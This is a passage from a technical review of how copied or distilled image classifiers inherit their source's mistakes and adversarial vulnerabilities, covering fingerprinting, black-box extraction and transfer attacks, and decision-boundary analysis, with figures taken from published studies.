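4. The owner draws only from the source's mistakes, which make up 1 − a of all inputs. The probability of clearing the suspect is therefore at least (b − F)/(1 − a).

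This bound gives protection only if the suspect is right more often than it agrees with the source. The independent CIFAR-10 networks agree with the source on 94.28% of images and are right on 93.97%, so the bound is negative. A single query would still clear such a network 54% of the time.

Godinot and colleagues suggest repeating the query and taking a majority vote, but this could make a false accusation more likely. On ImageNet, an independently trained network with the same architecture and data repeated 55% of another's wrong labels, so a majority vote over many mistakes would probably flag it as a copy. The owner needs a threshold higher than a majority, set by testing models known to be unrelated.

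Godinot and colleagues used such a threshold in their experiments, comparing methods by the share of stolen models each one flagged while wrongly flagging at most 5% of unrelated models. They tested the methods on two existing benchmarks, ModelReuse (flower and dog pictures) and SACBench (CIFAR-10). Their heuristic did better than the best of the more complex methods on the flower pictures, and about as well as the best on the dog pictures and SACBench.

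Those overall scores include many easy cases, in which the thief used the stolen model file unchanged or lightly edited. Copies trained on the source's answers were harder to catch. The table shows the share flagged with 100 queries.

| Method | Copies trained on soft labels | Copies trained on hard labels | Adversarial variant of hard-label copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ordinary images | 46% | 7% | 6% |
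| IPGuard | 64% | 12% | 2% |
| ModelDiff | 59% | 14% | 16% |
| ZestOfLIME | 74% | 38% | 29% |
| Source's mistakes (the simple heuristic) | 78% | 46% | 92% |
| SAC | 81% | 59% | 100% |

SAC did best in all three columns. It also uses images that the source misclassifies, but it compares the pattern of similarities among a model's answers instead of checking the answers one by one. IPGuard and ModelDiff rely on specially built inputs. The most informative comparison in the table is between random images and the source's mistakes, since both use unaltered pictures. The gap suggests that copies repeat more of the source's mistakes than the benchmarks' unrelated models do. But the simple heuristic missed more than half of the ordinary copies trained on hard labels, so the difference is often too small to identify a particular copy.

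Godinot and colleagues warn that the benchmarks may be too easy. Nearly every method solved the cases involving a stolen file. In SACBench, how often a model repeated the source's mistakes clearly separated the stolen models from the unrelated ones, and the models may not have varied enough. An unrelated model in these benchmarks may also have learned from a different dataset than the source did. It would then probably share fewer mistakes with the source than a model trained on the same data, making the stolen models easier to pick out.

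Ordinary images can also identify a model whose weights someone has edited. In *FBI*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) studied more than 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, made by modifying 35 existing models or the pictures sent to them. A tester who already knew every candidate could often identify the right one with fewer than three pictures. However, these classifiers kept most of the original weights, and the researchers assumed that the thief couldn't train a new model from scratch, so the results provide little evidence about mistakes that pass to a copy through the original model's answers alone.

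### Distillation with two controls

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) compared distilled copies with two kinds of control. Each copy learned from a mixture of true labels and the source's soft labels. The weight α on the soft labels was 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, so even the copies that depended most on the source learned partly from the true labels.

One control was an independent model trained only on true labels. In the main experiments, it had the same architecture and starting weights as the source but was trained on the data in a different order. Shared starting weights make this a demanding control because they can make separate networks agree more often. In one CIFAR-10 experiment by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, they reduced disagreement between networks from 8.0% to 5.7% of test images.

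The other control trained in the same way as the copy, but on soft labels that gave every class equal probability instead of on the source's answers. Soft labels can improve training by discouraging overconfidence, whatever they contain. This control keeps that effect but removes all information about the source.

For each source and each value of α, the researchers trained ten copies and tested whether they resembled the source more closely than both controls did. The table shows how often the models' top answers differed from the source's on test data, for the first of three sources on each task. Each figure for the uniform control is the lowest obtained across its three settings.

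| Task | Independent model | Uniform control | Distilled copy, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 4.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 15.3% | 19.0% | 15.1% |
| TinyImageNet, source trained with heavy augmentation | 19.6% | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| Spoken commands | 14.4% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| Next character in Shakespeare | 24.6% | 24.2% | 18.2% |

On house numbers and on TinyImageNet with the normal source, distillation hardly changed the agreement. The limits on d help explain why. The normal TinyImageNet source was right on only 60.5% of test images, yet the independent model agreed with it on 84.7%. The two must therefore have given the same wrong label to at least 24% of the images, about 61% of the source's errors. Distillation could therefore add much less agreement than a comparison without a control would suggest.

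An improvement in accuracy also doesn't show that a copy has learned much from its source. The study cites 2021 work by Stanton and colleagues in which students improved even when their teachers had random weights. In the study's own experiments, the uniform control was often the most accurate model. On house numbers, it reached 95.7%, compared with 95.4% for the best distilled copies.

The uniform control does not rule out the possibility that distillation itself makes networks more alike, even when their sources differ. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also distilled networks from pairs of teachers. When a student from one run was wrong about a CIFAR-10 image, a student from another run gave a different answer 47% of the time, compared with 54% for ordinary networks. The reported amount of training implies that each student had its own teachers. If so, distillation made the students more alike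 without a common source. A copy distilled from a different, equally accurate source would be a better control, because it would show how much of the extra agreement depends on this source's particular answers.

### When the source has mistakes to teach

A source can pass on a wrong answer directly only if it gives one during the copy's training. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, source and copy trained on the same data, and the normal TinyImageNet source was right on 99.98% of its training images, so the copy saw very few wrong top answers. The researchers then trained new sources with RandAugment, which randomly distorts the training pictures. These sources were right on only 84% of the training data but did better on test images than the normal source. When they were used, distillation cut disagreement between source and copy by about six points.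 Augmentation also changed the probabilities that the sources gave to other classes, so the wrong top answers may not account for the whole effect.

The loss function shows how the mistake passes over. Write s for the probability that the copy gives to a class, t for the source's probability, and y for the true label, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The loss changes with the copy's raw score for that class at the rate

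(1 − α)(s − y) + α(s − t) = s − [(1 − α)y + αt].

Training moves the copy's probability on each training picture towards (1 − α)y + αt, a weighted average of the truth y and the source's answer t.

Suppose the source assigns a training picture of a cat 60% probability of "dog" and 40% of "cat". With α = 0.9, the copy's target is 54% dog and 46% cat, so it learns the wrong label. With α = 0.5, the target is 30% dog and 70% cat, which favors the true label. If the source assigns all its probability to "cat", the target is the true label at any α, and the source's answer adds no information beyond that label.

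The study found that distillation raised agreement on the source's wrong answers more than on its right ones. With the augmented TinyImageNet sources and α = 0.9, agreement on wrong answers was about 12 points higher than in the best control, while the comparable gain with the normal sources was about 0.2 points. For the Shakespeare model, the largest gains were about 10 points on wrong answers and just over 2 on right ones.

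These gains don't by themselves show that distillation transfers errors more readily than right answers, because independent models already agree on most right answers. The separately trained CIFAR-10 networks agreed on 97.4% of the images that one of them got right, but on only 46% of those it got wrong. If distillation removed a tenth of the disagreements of both kinds, agreement would rise by about 0.3 points on right answers and 5.4 points on wrong ones. A fairer comparison would use the proportion of disagreements that distillation removed in each group. Either way, the gain on wrong answers matters to someone deploying the copy, because the copy repeats more of the source's mistakes than an independent model would.

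In the experiment with the misspelled "the", the researchers counted how often each model completed "th" as "tha" or "the" on ordinary text. The results for the copies and the independent models are averages of ten runs.

| Model | "tha" | "the" |
|---|---|---|
| Source trained on the misspelling | 454 | 285 |
| Independent model | 106 | 665 |
| Distilled copy, α = 0.1 | 106 | 676 |
| Distilled copy, α = 0.5 | 199 | 583 |
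| Distilled copy, α = 0.9 | 436 | 344 |

The independent models' 106 completions are a better baseline than zero, because they presumably include the beginnings of words such as "that". The source produced 348 more completions than this baseline, and the copy with α = 0.9 produced 330 more, or about 95% of the source's excess. The copy with α = 0.5 produced 27% of the excess, and the copy with α = 0.1 produced none. This steep rise fits the weighted average in the loss, because "e" remains the more probable letter as long as the true text has enough weight. A thief who trains a copy only on the source's answers has no true text, which is equivalent to α = 1. The copy could then counter a wrong answer in its training data only with what it learned from the source's other answers.

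## Adversarial errors in copies compared with independent models

In the misspelling experiment, the copies trained on answers that showed the source's preference for "tha". Adversarial errors reach a copy less directly. A query set of ordinary photographs contains no adversarial examples, so the copy never trains on the source's wrong answers to them. If the copy still fails on more adversarial examples than an independent model does, the source's answers to ordinary photographs must have shaped the copy's behaviour on altered ones.

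### Adversarial examples made on the source

Ojha, Li and colleagues measured this effect in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*. For each of their sources, which were existing networks trained on ImageNet, they trained distilled students and independent students of the same architecture, with two runs of each kind. They altered 5,000 random test images with five steps of the basic iterative method, using the source's gradients. They counted an image as fooling a model if the alteration changed the model's answer. About 85% of the altered images fooled the source, and the researchers tested only those on the students. For the ResNet50 source, that left about 4,240 images.

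The distilled students learned from the true labels and from the source in one of three ways. Some matched the source's class probabilities, the only one of the three methods available to someone who can only query the source. Others matched the source's activations, the numbers that pass between layers, near the middle of the network. A third group used activations from just before the output. Their loss pulled the student's activations for a picture towards the source's for the same picture, and away from the source's for pictures of other classes.

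The table shows what share of the images fooled each kind of student. ViT, a vision transformer, cuts an image into patches and computes how they relate to one another. The other models are convolutional networks.

| Source and student | Independent | Matched probabilities | Matched middle layer | Matched late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: ResNet50 to ResNet18 | 44.2% | 52.0% | 48.3% | 50.5% |
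| ImageNet: VGG19 to VGG11 | 62.3% | 69.7% | 79.8% | 70.5% |
| ImageNet: VGG19 to ResNet18 | 36.2% | 43.0% | 47.7% | 49.0% |
| ImageNet: ViT to ResNet18 | 21.9% | 21.6% | 23.3% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-100: Wide ResNet to ShuffleNet | 31.2% | 48.6% | 62.6% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-100: VGG13 to VGG8 | 42.4% | 51.9% | 49.8% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100: ResNet50 to MobileNetV2 | 36.6% | 43.3% | 43.9% | 46.1% |

For ResNet50 and ResNet18, the excess transfer was 4 to 8 points. With VGG19 as the source, it was 7 to 17 points for VGG11 students and 7 to 13 for ResNet18 students. The students that matched probabilities are the closest to a stolen copy. Their excess was 7 to 8 points in all three convolutional pairs on ImageNet and 7 to 17 points on CIFAR-100.

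Most of the transfer would have happened without distillation. In the three convolutional pairs on ImageNet, the transfer rate for the independent student was 84% to 89% of the rate for the student trained to match the teacher's probabilities.

The transformer's adversarial examples did not clearly fool its copies more often than they fooled independent students. The differences ranged from −0.4 to 1.5 points, with reported margins of error of up to 0.5 points on the individual rates. The baseline rate for the independent students, again ResNet18s, was also much lower. The source's probabilities had the same weight in the loss as they did for VGG19 and VGG11, so a weaker training signal does not explain the result. Ojha and colleagues attribute it to the difference in architecture.

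Two runs per setting give only a rough idea of how much students vary. The margin of error was largest, at 2.4 points, for the ResNet18s that matched ResNet50's probabilities. If that margin is half the distance between the two runs, their rates were about 49.5% and 54.4%, both above the independent students' 44.2%. Both runs also used the same ResNet50 as the source, so they do not show how much the gap would vary between separately trained ResNet50s.

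### A check for general fragility

To test whether distilled students are simply easier to fool, Ojha and colleagues made a second batch of adversarial examples on a ResNet18 that had played no part in training the VGG11 students. These examples fooled the independent VGG11s 69.0% of the time and the distilled ones 70.5% to 70.7% of the time, a gap of 1.5 to 1.7 points. For examples made on the students' own teacher, the gap was 7.5 to 17.5 points.

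This rules out general fragility as the main cause of the excess in the VGG pair. The second batch was strong enough to reveal a difference, since it fooled the independent students more often than the first batch had. A small general effect remains possible, but subtracting it would leave an excess of about 6 points for the students that matched probabilities. The researchers ran this check on only one pair of architectures.

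Higher accuracy was another possible cause, because distillation had made the ResNet18 students 0.5 to 0.9 points more accurate than the independent ones. To test this, the researchers changed the loss weights and selected distilled students with accuracies of 69.2% to 70.1%, compared with 70.0% for the independent student. ResNet50's adversarial examples still fooled these distilled students more often than the independent student.

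As with ordinary mistakes, a stricter control would be a student distilled from a different source, here a second, separately trained VGG19. The paper makes a similar comparison for tolerance of colour changes. An independent ResNet18 gave the same answer to a picture and a recoloured version of it 71.3% of the time. The figure was 74.0% for a student that matched the probabilities of an ordinary ResNet50, and 82.1% for one that matched those of a ResNet50 trained on recoloured pictures. About 3 of the second student's 11 extra points over the independent model therefore came from distillation in general, and 8 from what its particular source had learned. The adversarial experiment has no such comparison, so it is unknown how much of its effect came from each.

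Training the students on true labels, which a thief usually lacks, may have reduced the excess. But a thief may have fewer pictures, or pictures of the wrong kind, so the excess could be smaller in stolen copies than in these students.

The rates also count any change of answer, so they do not measure how often a student made the same mistake as the source. The paper does not state the maximum change per pixel, which makes its baselines hard to compare with those of other studies. Its figures are averages over every example that fooled the source, but an owner who selects examples carefully can find a much larger gap between copies and independent models.

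Despite these limits, the experiment is good evidence that a convolutional copy can inherit some adversarial errors from a convolutional source. Ojha and colleagues attribute this to the copy's decision boundary coming to resemble the source's.

### Adversarial examples made on the copy

Attackers usually need errors to pass the other way, from the copy to the source. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) reported the first attack to use this transfer against a remotely hosted neural network.

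The researchers created the target themselves by uploading 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST to MetaMind, a company whose service trained classifiers automatically. After 36 hours the service produced a network with an accuracy of 94.97%. The researchers could see only the network's top label for each query, not its architecture or weights. They later did the same with services run by Amazon and Google. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google service was meant for customers' own data, unlike Google's ready-made Cloud Vision service. The experiments therefore realistically limited what an attacker could see, but the targets were small digit classifiers, not the companies' own products.

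To copy the MetaMind network, the researchers took 150 digits from the MNIST test set, obtained labels for them from the service and trained a small network g on the answers. They then made a new query from each picture x:

x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ g_c(x)).

Here c is the label that the service gave to x, g_c is the copy's output for that class, and λ is 0.1. The formula moves each pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises g_c. The researchers wanted to query the service along directions in which the output changes quickly, because random noise had proved useless for training a copy. They doubled the number of pictures in each round and retrained the copy on all of them.

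After six rounds, the copy was right on 81.2% of the test digits that it had not started from. The researchers used FGSM on the copy to alter all 10,000 test digits, with ε = 0.3, and sent them to MetaMind, whose hosted network misclassified 84.24% of them. In a second attempt, they started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. That copy was right on only 67.0% of test digits, but its adversarial examples had a success rate of 78.72%.

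The researchers trained both neural networks and simple linear models (logistic regression) as copies for Amazon and Google. The table shows the share of altered digits that each service misclassified. For the 2,000-query row, the researchers altered only a random selection of pictures in the later rounds and periodically reversed the direction of the step.

| Queries | Amazon, neural copy | Amazon, linear copy | Google, neural copy | Google, linear copy |
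|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.4% | 96.2% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
| 2,000 | 95.7% | 95.8% | 91.6% | 97.7% |
| 6,400 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 92.1% |

These results showed that an attacker could fool a hosted classifier after a few hundred or a few thousand queries, but not that the copies had inherited the classifiers' errors, because the researchers did not attack the same services with an independently trained model. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), which reports the same experiments on Amazon and Google, also found that adversarial examples passed between models whether they were trained with the same technique or different ones. Adversarial examples made on an independent model would therefore probably have fooled the services some of the time.

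### How high the missing baseline might be

Details of the experiments suggest that adversarial examples made with an independent model would also have fooled the network often. A change of 0.3 to every pixel is large, and as the changes grew, the MetaMind network increasingly labelled images as 4s or 8s, regardless of the original digit. At ε = 0.25, it labelled 89% of the altered 3s as 8s. An attack can push images into one or two favoured classes without a faithful copy of the network's decision boundary.

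Amazon's documentation indicated that its classifier was a logistic regression. Such linear models are extremely vulnerable to adversarial changes, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with their classifier of 3s and 7s. A separately trained linear model might have learned a direction close enough to Amazon's to cause similar errors. The rates also include digits that the services misclassified without any alteration, about 8% of the test set for both Amazon and Google.

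How well adversarial examples transfer from a copy to its source depends on the source's robustness as well as the quality of the copy. Papernot and colleagues trained a local digit classifier on adversarial examples with ε = 0.3 and then copied it by the same method. Adversarial examples made with FGSM on the copy fooled the copy 93.55% of the time but the source only 1.31% of the time. The copy had not acquired the source's resistance, and the near-zero transfer rate in this case reflects the source's adversarial training.

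If inherited errors caused the transfer, better copies should produce adversarial examples that transfer more often. The neural copies of the Amazon and Google classifiers improved between 800 and 6,400 queries. But more training data would also improve an independent model, and might make its examples transfer more often too. Papernot and colleagues concluded from three copies of a traffic-sign classifier that accuracy and transfer were not strongly correlated. In their figures for nine copies of a digit classifier, each with a different architecture, the correlation was about 0.88. Differences in architecture could have caused both the higher accuracy and the higher transfer, so neither set of copies settles the question.

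An experimenter could easily add the missing control by training a model with the copy's architecture on the same pictures, but with their true labels, and using it to make adversarial examples from the same test digits. Each artificial query could keep the label of the digit it was made from, as long as a person could still recognise that digit. The difference between the two models' success rates against the hosted classifier would then show how much the service's answers had added to the copy's success rate.

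### Later work on commercial services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked four leading commercial vision services with models they had trained locally and apparently without using the services' answers. They tried 180 combinations of network, training method and attack, each on 200 starting images. Services can return several labels for one picture and use different names for the same object, so the researchers counted an answer as wrong only if none of its labels was equivalent to the true one.

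With randomly chosen settings, the services misclassified 6% to 23% of the altered photographs. Always using FGSM raised the rate by 7.3 points. The earlier work lacked such baselines, which measure what an attacker can achieve without a copy. Subtracting them from the 79% to 98% rates for hosted digit classifiers would be meaningless, because the tasks, models and counting rules differ. A valid comparison would need copies of these four services.

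In *CloudLeak* (2020), Yu and colleagues trained copies on the answers of services from Microsoft, Face++, IBM, Google and Clarifai, using about 3,000 queries. They started from networks such as VGG19, which had already learned to classify other pictures, and retrained some of the layers. Errors that such a copy shares with a service may come from the earlier training, so the independent model used as a control should start from the same network and learn the new task from true labels.

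### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Few recent studies compare adversarial transfer between a network and its copy with transfer between that network and an independent model. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* has careful controls, but it covers ordinary test data and a planted misspelling, not inputs altered to fool the source network.

Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, measured transfer from copies to their sources without an independent model for comparison. Their results show how misleading a raw transfer rate can be. They copied a small convolutional CIFAR-10 classifier by four methods, using up to 102,400 queries and only the top labels. The copies agreed with the source on 23% to 31% of test images, when guessing would give 10%. Yet 44% to 51% of the images altered to fool the copies changed the source's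 answer.

Targeted attacks on the same copies, by contrast, mostly failed. The source gave the label the attacker wanted for only 2% to 6% of the images, fewer than the 11% expected from a random choice among the nine wrong labels. The copies evidently held little information about which class lay beyond each part of the source's boundary, and the source was probably just easy to disturb. On MNIST, one copy agreed with its source on 87% of test images, but only 12% of the adversarial examples made from the copy changed the source's answer.

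The study mainly tested spiking networks, whose units exchange brief pulses. The versions it tested turn each pixel into random pulses, so the same image can receive different labels each time the network is queried. On unaltered CIFAR-10 test images, the spiking network gave its most common answer 80.9% of the time on average. Two queries with the same image would therefore produce different labels at least 19% of the time. The reported transfer rates for this network were 30% to 41%, so about half or more of the apparent transfer could have occurred without any attack. Moshruba and Parsa acknowledge that their single-query measure may overstate transfer for this reason.

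*Teach Me to Trick* (2025) distils a student from several teachers at once and uses it to make adversarial examples for other networks. It reports that these examples transfer at least as well as those made on larger groups of the teachers themselves. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) studies students that learn from robust teachers how to resist attacks. It reports that the students become more robust when more of the adversarial examples made on them also fool the teacher. A student that shares weaknesses with its teacher during training can therefore end up more robust, which is a different outcome from inheriting the teacher's errors.

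The largest recent comparison, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026), includes no copies. It covers nine attacks and 181 publicly available image classifiers, some of them defended against adversarial examples. Attacks worked better when the model used to make the examples and the target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, examples made on undefended models reduced accuracy by about 49 percentage points more than examples made on the most effective defended model. A study that attacked an undefended target using an undefended copy and a defended independent model could therefore find that the copy's examples worked much better, even if the copy had inherited none of the target's errors.

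## When one change to an input crosses both decision boundaries

*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* attributes the students' extra adversarial errors to their decision boundaries coming to resemble the teacher's. For two linear classifiers, a short calculation shows how closely the boundaries must match before one change to a picture makes both misclassify it.

### Two linear classifiers

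Let the source's score be f(x) = w · x + b and the copy's score be g(x) = v · x + c. As in the earlier classifier of 7s and 3s, a positive score means "7" and a negative score means "3". The weight vectors w and v both have length 1, so the score of a 7 equals its margin. Margins and steps are straight-line distances here (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), not the largest change to any single pixel.

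The quickest way to lower the source's score is to step directly against its weights. A step of length e gives x′ = x − ew, which lowers the source's score by e and the copy's score by

e (v · w) = e cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. The step fools the source if e exceeds the source's margin, and it transfers if e cos θ also exceeds the copy's margin.

Suppose that both margins are 1 and the step length e is 1.5. If the cosine is 0.8, the copy's score falls by 1.2 and the example transfers. If the cosine is 0.5, the score falls by only 0.75 and the copy still classifies the input correctly, although a step longer than 2 would cross its boundary too. A longer step can make up for a poor match in direction if the angle is less than 90 degrees.

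The length of the step therefore affects the excess transfer. If a copy has a cosine of 0.95 and an independent model has a cosine of 0.8, again with margins of 1, steps between about 1.05 and 1.25 fool the source and the copy but not the independent model. Longer steps fool all three, so an experiment that used only long steps would find no excess, even though the copy's boundary matches the source's much better.

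Errors can also transfer in only one direction. If the source's margin is 0.5, the copy's is 1.4 and the cosine between their weight vectors is 0.8, a step of length 1.5 against the source's weights fools the source but not the copy, whose score drops by only 1.2. A step of the same length against the copy's weights fools both, because it lowers the copy's score by 1.5 and the source's by 1.2.

### The same calculation for a network

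A deep network has no single weight vector, but for small changes its loss is roughly linear, and the input gradient takes the place of the weights. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used this approximation to estimate transfer between any two models. Let A be the attacked model, on which someone prepares the example, and B the receiving model. A step of length ε along A's gradient raises B's loss by about

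Δℓ_B ≈ ε (∇ℓ_A · ∇ℓ_B) / ‖∇ℓ_A‖ = ε R S.

R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, called gradient alignment. S is the size of B's gradient, ‖∇ℓ_B‖. Since R is at most 1, B's loss rises by at most εS, which is the rise from attacking B directly.

The margin depends on the size of the gradient relative to how much the loss must rise before the label changes, so a large S does not by itself mean a small margin. For example, doubling all the weights and the constant of a linear classifier doubles its gradient and every score but leaves the boundary where it was.

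Demontis and colleagues add a third quantity, the variability of A's loss surface. They imagine training A's algorithm on many samples from the same distribution and take the variance of the loss at a given picture:

V = E[ℓ_A²] − (E[ℓ_A])².

The first-order formula has no term for V because it is based on a linear approximation of the loss. An iterated attack moves the input to a local maximum of A's loss. If these maxima shift whenever the training sample changes, a maximum found on A may not exist on B.

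Demontis and colleagues tested all three quantities on classifiers trained to separate 8s from 9s in MNIST. They used several linear models, support vector machines with curved boundaries, small neural networks and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They trained a more flexible and a less flexible version of each type. The attacked and receiving models were trained on separate sets of 5,900 digits with true labels, so they were independent of each other.

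For every type of model with gradients, the more flexible version had larger gradients and made more errors under direct attack. This pattern did not hold between types, as the flexible logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model. Less flexible models also had less variable loss surfaces, and adversarial examples made on them transferred better on average, even when the attacked model had trained on only a fifth of the data.

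As the formula suggests, transferred attacks came closer to doing as much damage as direct ones when the two models' gradients were better aligned. The changes that fooled the two models were also more similar. Both correlations with alignment were statistically significant. The main findings also held for classifiers of Android malware, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to a program but could not remove any.

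The random forests show that adversarial errors can transfer to a model without gradients. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002, and an attack on another model happened to raise that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Changes that were spread over the whole picture easily crossed such thresholds. The forests were much more robust on the malware, where the attack altered only a few features.

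A copy may fail more often than an independent model for two reasons, which correspond to R and S. Its gradients may point more nearly in the source's direction (R), which would be inheritance, or they may be larger relative to its scores (S), which would make it more fragile whichever model the attacker used. Ojha and colleagues checked for this general fragility by testing their students on examples made on an unrelated network.

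### How close the boundaries of independent models lie

A step can cross a boundary without following the gradient exactly. If the margin is 1 and the step has length 5, the cosine between the step and the gradient needs to be at least 0.2 under the linear approximation. The squared cosines of mutually perpendicular directions with the same gradient add up to at most 1, so at most 1/0.2² = 25 such directions can each have a cosine of at least 0.2.

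In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved that this maximum is attainable and used the construction to count the directions that fool real networks. For two fully connected MNIST networks, they found an average of 44.3 perpendicular steps per digit, each of length at most 5, that fooled the attacked network. Of these, 24.9 also fooled the second network. The directions form a continuous region of errors, since a random step of length 5 within the space they span fooled the attacked network 99% of the time and the second network 89% of the time.

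The paper's headline figure of about 25 shared dimensions comes from this one pair. For two convolutional networks, an average of 15.2 directions worked on the attacked network, and only 2.2 of them transferred. A step of 5 is also long for these digits, since a logistic regression's boundary was on average only about 4 away in the direction of the nearest real digit from another class.

Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distances between the decision boundaries of a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network. From each test digit, they moved in a straight line and recorded where each model changed its answer. The lines led towards the nearest digit of another class, an adversarial example, or random noise that the model assigned to another class. For most pairs of models and directions, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the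 digit to the first model's boundary. The main exception was in the adversarial direction, where the gaps were much larger when the support vector machine was the attacked model.

In the adversarial direction, the attacked network's boundary was 1.64 from the digit, and the average gap between its boundary and a second neural network's was 0.32. An example that stops just past the first boundary may therefore not reach the second, but a step of 5 will usually cross both. When the second network had trained on adversarial examples, the gap grew to 0.63, which brings the total distance to 2.27, still less than half the step.

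Some of this overlap comes from the task itself. Tramèr and colleagues shifted each test image of a 3 or a 7 by a length of 4, in the direction from the average image of its own class to the average image of the other, without attacking any model. This lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. An attack on a source model may move images partly in this direction, and it would then fool copies and independent models alike.

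Two accurate models can both be vulnerable to adversarial changes without being fooled by the same ones. In another experiment, Tramèr and colleagues gave two central pixels opposite signs in every image of a 3 and the same sign in every image of a 7. Neither pixel alone indicates the class, so a linear model could not use the pattern. A quadratic model can multiply the pixels together, and it learned to rely on the pattern. The linear model failed under the usual gradient step, and the quadratic model failed when the signs of the two pixels changed. Neither change fooled the other model, although more than 60% of adversarial examples had transferred between models of these types on unmodified digits.

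### Nearly perpendicular gradients

The first-order formula works less well on larger networks. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016), Liu, Chen and colleagues compared five ImageNet networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet) on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. For each pair of networks, the average cosine between their gradients was between 0.01 and 0.04, so the gradients were almost perpendicular. Yet a long step along one network's gradient made another network misclassify 75% to 93% of the photographs.

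The table shows the root mean square change per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. For the attacks, it also shows how often the altered photographs fooled networks other than the one attacked.

| Change to the photograph | Size | Share that fooled a network |
|---|---|---|
| Single step along the gradient | about 23.5 | 75–93% |
| Large change found by repeated steps | 22.5–23.8 | 61–95% |
| Random noise | 23.6 | 14–33% |
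| Small change found by repeated steps | 1.2–1.6 | 0–16% |

Both the length and the direction of the change matter. Noise of the same size as the adversarial changes caused far fewer errors. The small adversarial changes fooled the attacked network every time but rarely fooled another network.

A cosine of 0.02 between the networks' gradients is small, but far larger than chance would produce. The networks take images of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. Two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026.

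Even when the cosine is small, a longer change moves the input further in the direction of the receiving network's gradient. With a cosine of 0.02, a change of length 23.5 moves it 0.47 in that direction. The small changes that fooled the attacked networks had lengths of 1.2 to 1.6, and they were not necessarily the smallest possible. The linear estimate might therefore explain some of the transfer, but probably not success on more than three-quarters of the photographs.

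The linear estimate also uses the gradient only at the original photograph, but Liu and colleagues found that the gradient's direction changes greatly over larger distances. Each network's gradient may contain a small part that all the networks share and a large part of its own, which varies from place to place. Two gradients would have a cosine of 0.02 if the shared part made up 2% of their squared length, or about 14% of their length. Over a long step, the receiving network's own part would tend to cancel out while the shared part kept pushing its loss in the same direction. Liu and colleagues did not test this idea, but it would explain why small changes rarely transferred. It also fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that adversarial examples transferred better from models with less variable loss surfaces.

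A map of the labels that the five networks gave to altered versions of one photograph suggests how their decision boundaries can match when their gradients do not. Liu and colleagues altered the photograph along VGG-16's gradient and along a random direction perpendicular to it. The regions where the networks still gave the correct label had similar outlines, and all five were narrower along the gradient than across it. VGG-16's region contained a small hole where only VGG-16 gave a wrong label, so an attack that makes only a small change could end there and fool only VGG-16. The map covers one photograph and one plane, so it gives little evidence of how well the boundaries match in general.

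The networks' wrong labels matched much less often. When a gradient step on VGG-16 fooled both VGG-16 and another network, the two gave the same wrong label only 15% to 21% of the time. When an attack on a single network targeted a chosen label, another network gave that label for at most 5% of the photographs. Two models can therefore have similar boundaries around the correct class and a high transfer rate, but a low same-label transfer rate.

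### Explanation or restatement

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, argue that whether a single adversarial example transfers depends only on the models' decision boundaries. If the attacked model labels an input x correctly but mislabels the altered version x′, one of its boundaries must separate the two. The example also fools a second model if and only if one of that model's boundaries separates x from x′.

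Katzir and Elovici offer this argument in response to two objections to explaining transfer by boundary similarity. First, similarity is the same in both directions, while transfer rates often differ between them. Second, models with similar boundaries should give the same labels, while same-label transfer is much rarer than transfer with any wrong label. They reply that overall similarity only makes transfer more likely, and that whether a given example transfers depends on the boundaries around it. The earlier calculations support them on both points. Unequal margins can make transfer one-sided even though the angle is the same in both directions, and Liu and colleagues' networks had similar boundaries around the correct class but often assigned different labels beyond them.

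The argument is sound, but it follows directly from the definitions, since "x′ lies across the copy's boundary" means that the copy changed its answer. It does not explain why a copy's boundary should lie closer to the source's than an independent model's does. Similarly, gradient alignment can predict which examples will transfer, but it does not explain how training on the source's answers aligned the gradients.

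Katzir and Elovici's experiments are also useful because their attack stops very close to the attacked network's boundary. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 MNIST digits and tested them on 100 other networks with the same architecture and training data but different starting weights. On average, an example fooled 8% of these networks, and 2% gave the same wrong label as the attacked one. For CIFAR-10 networks, the figures were 36% and 23%.

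By comparison, Tramèr and colleagues' gradient steps of length 5 transferred 94% of the time between fully connected MNIST networks and 69% of the time between convolutional ones. The networks and attacks differ, but steps that barely cross the first boundary would be expected to land in the gap before the second. The rates also depended heavily on the starting picture. In the MNIST experiment, the share of networks fooled had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points among examples made from the same digit and 18 points across all examples. Two studies could therefore report quite different transfer rates for the same pair of models just because they used different pictures.

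### Why matching outputs could align boundaries

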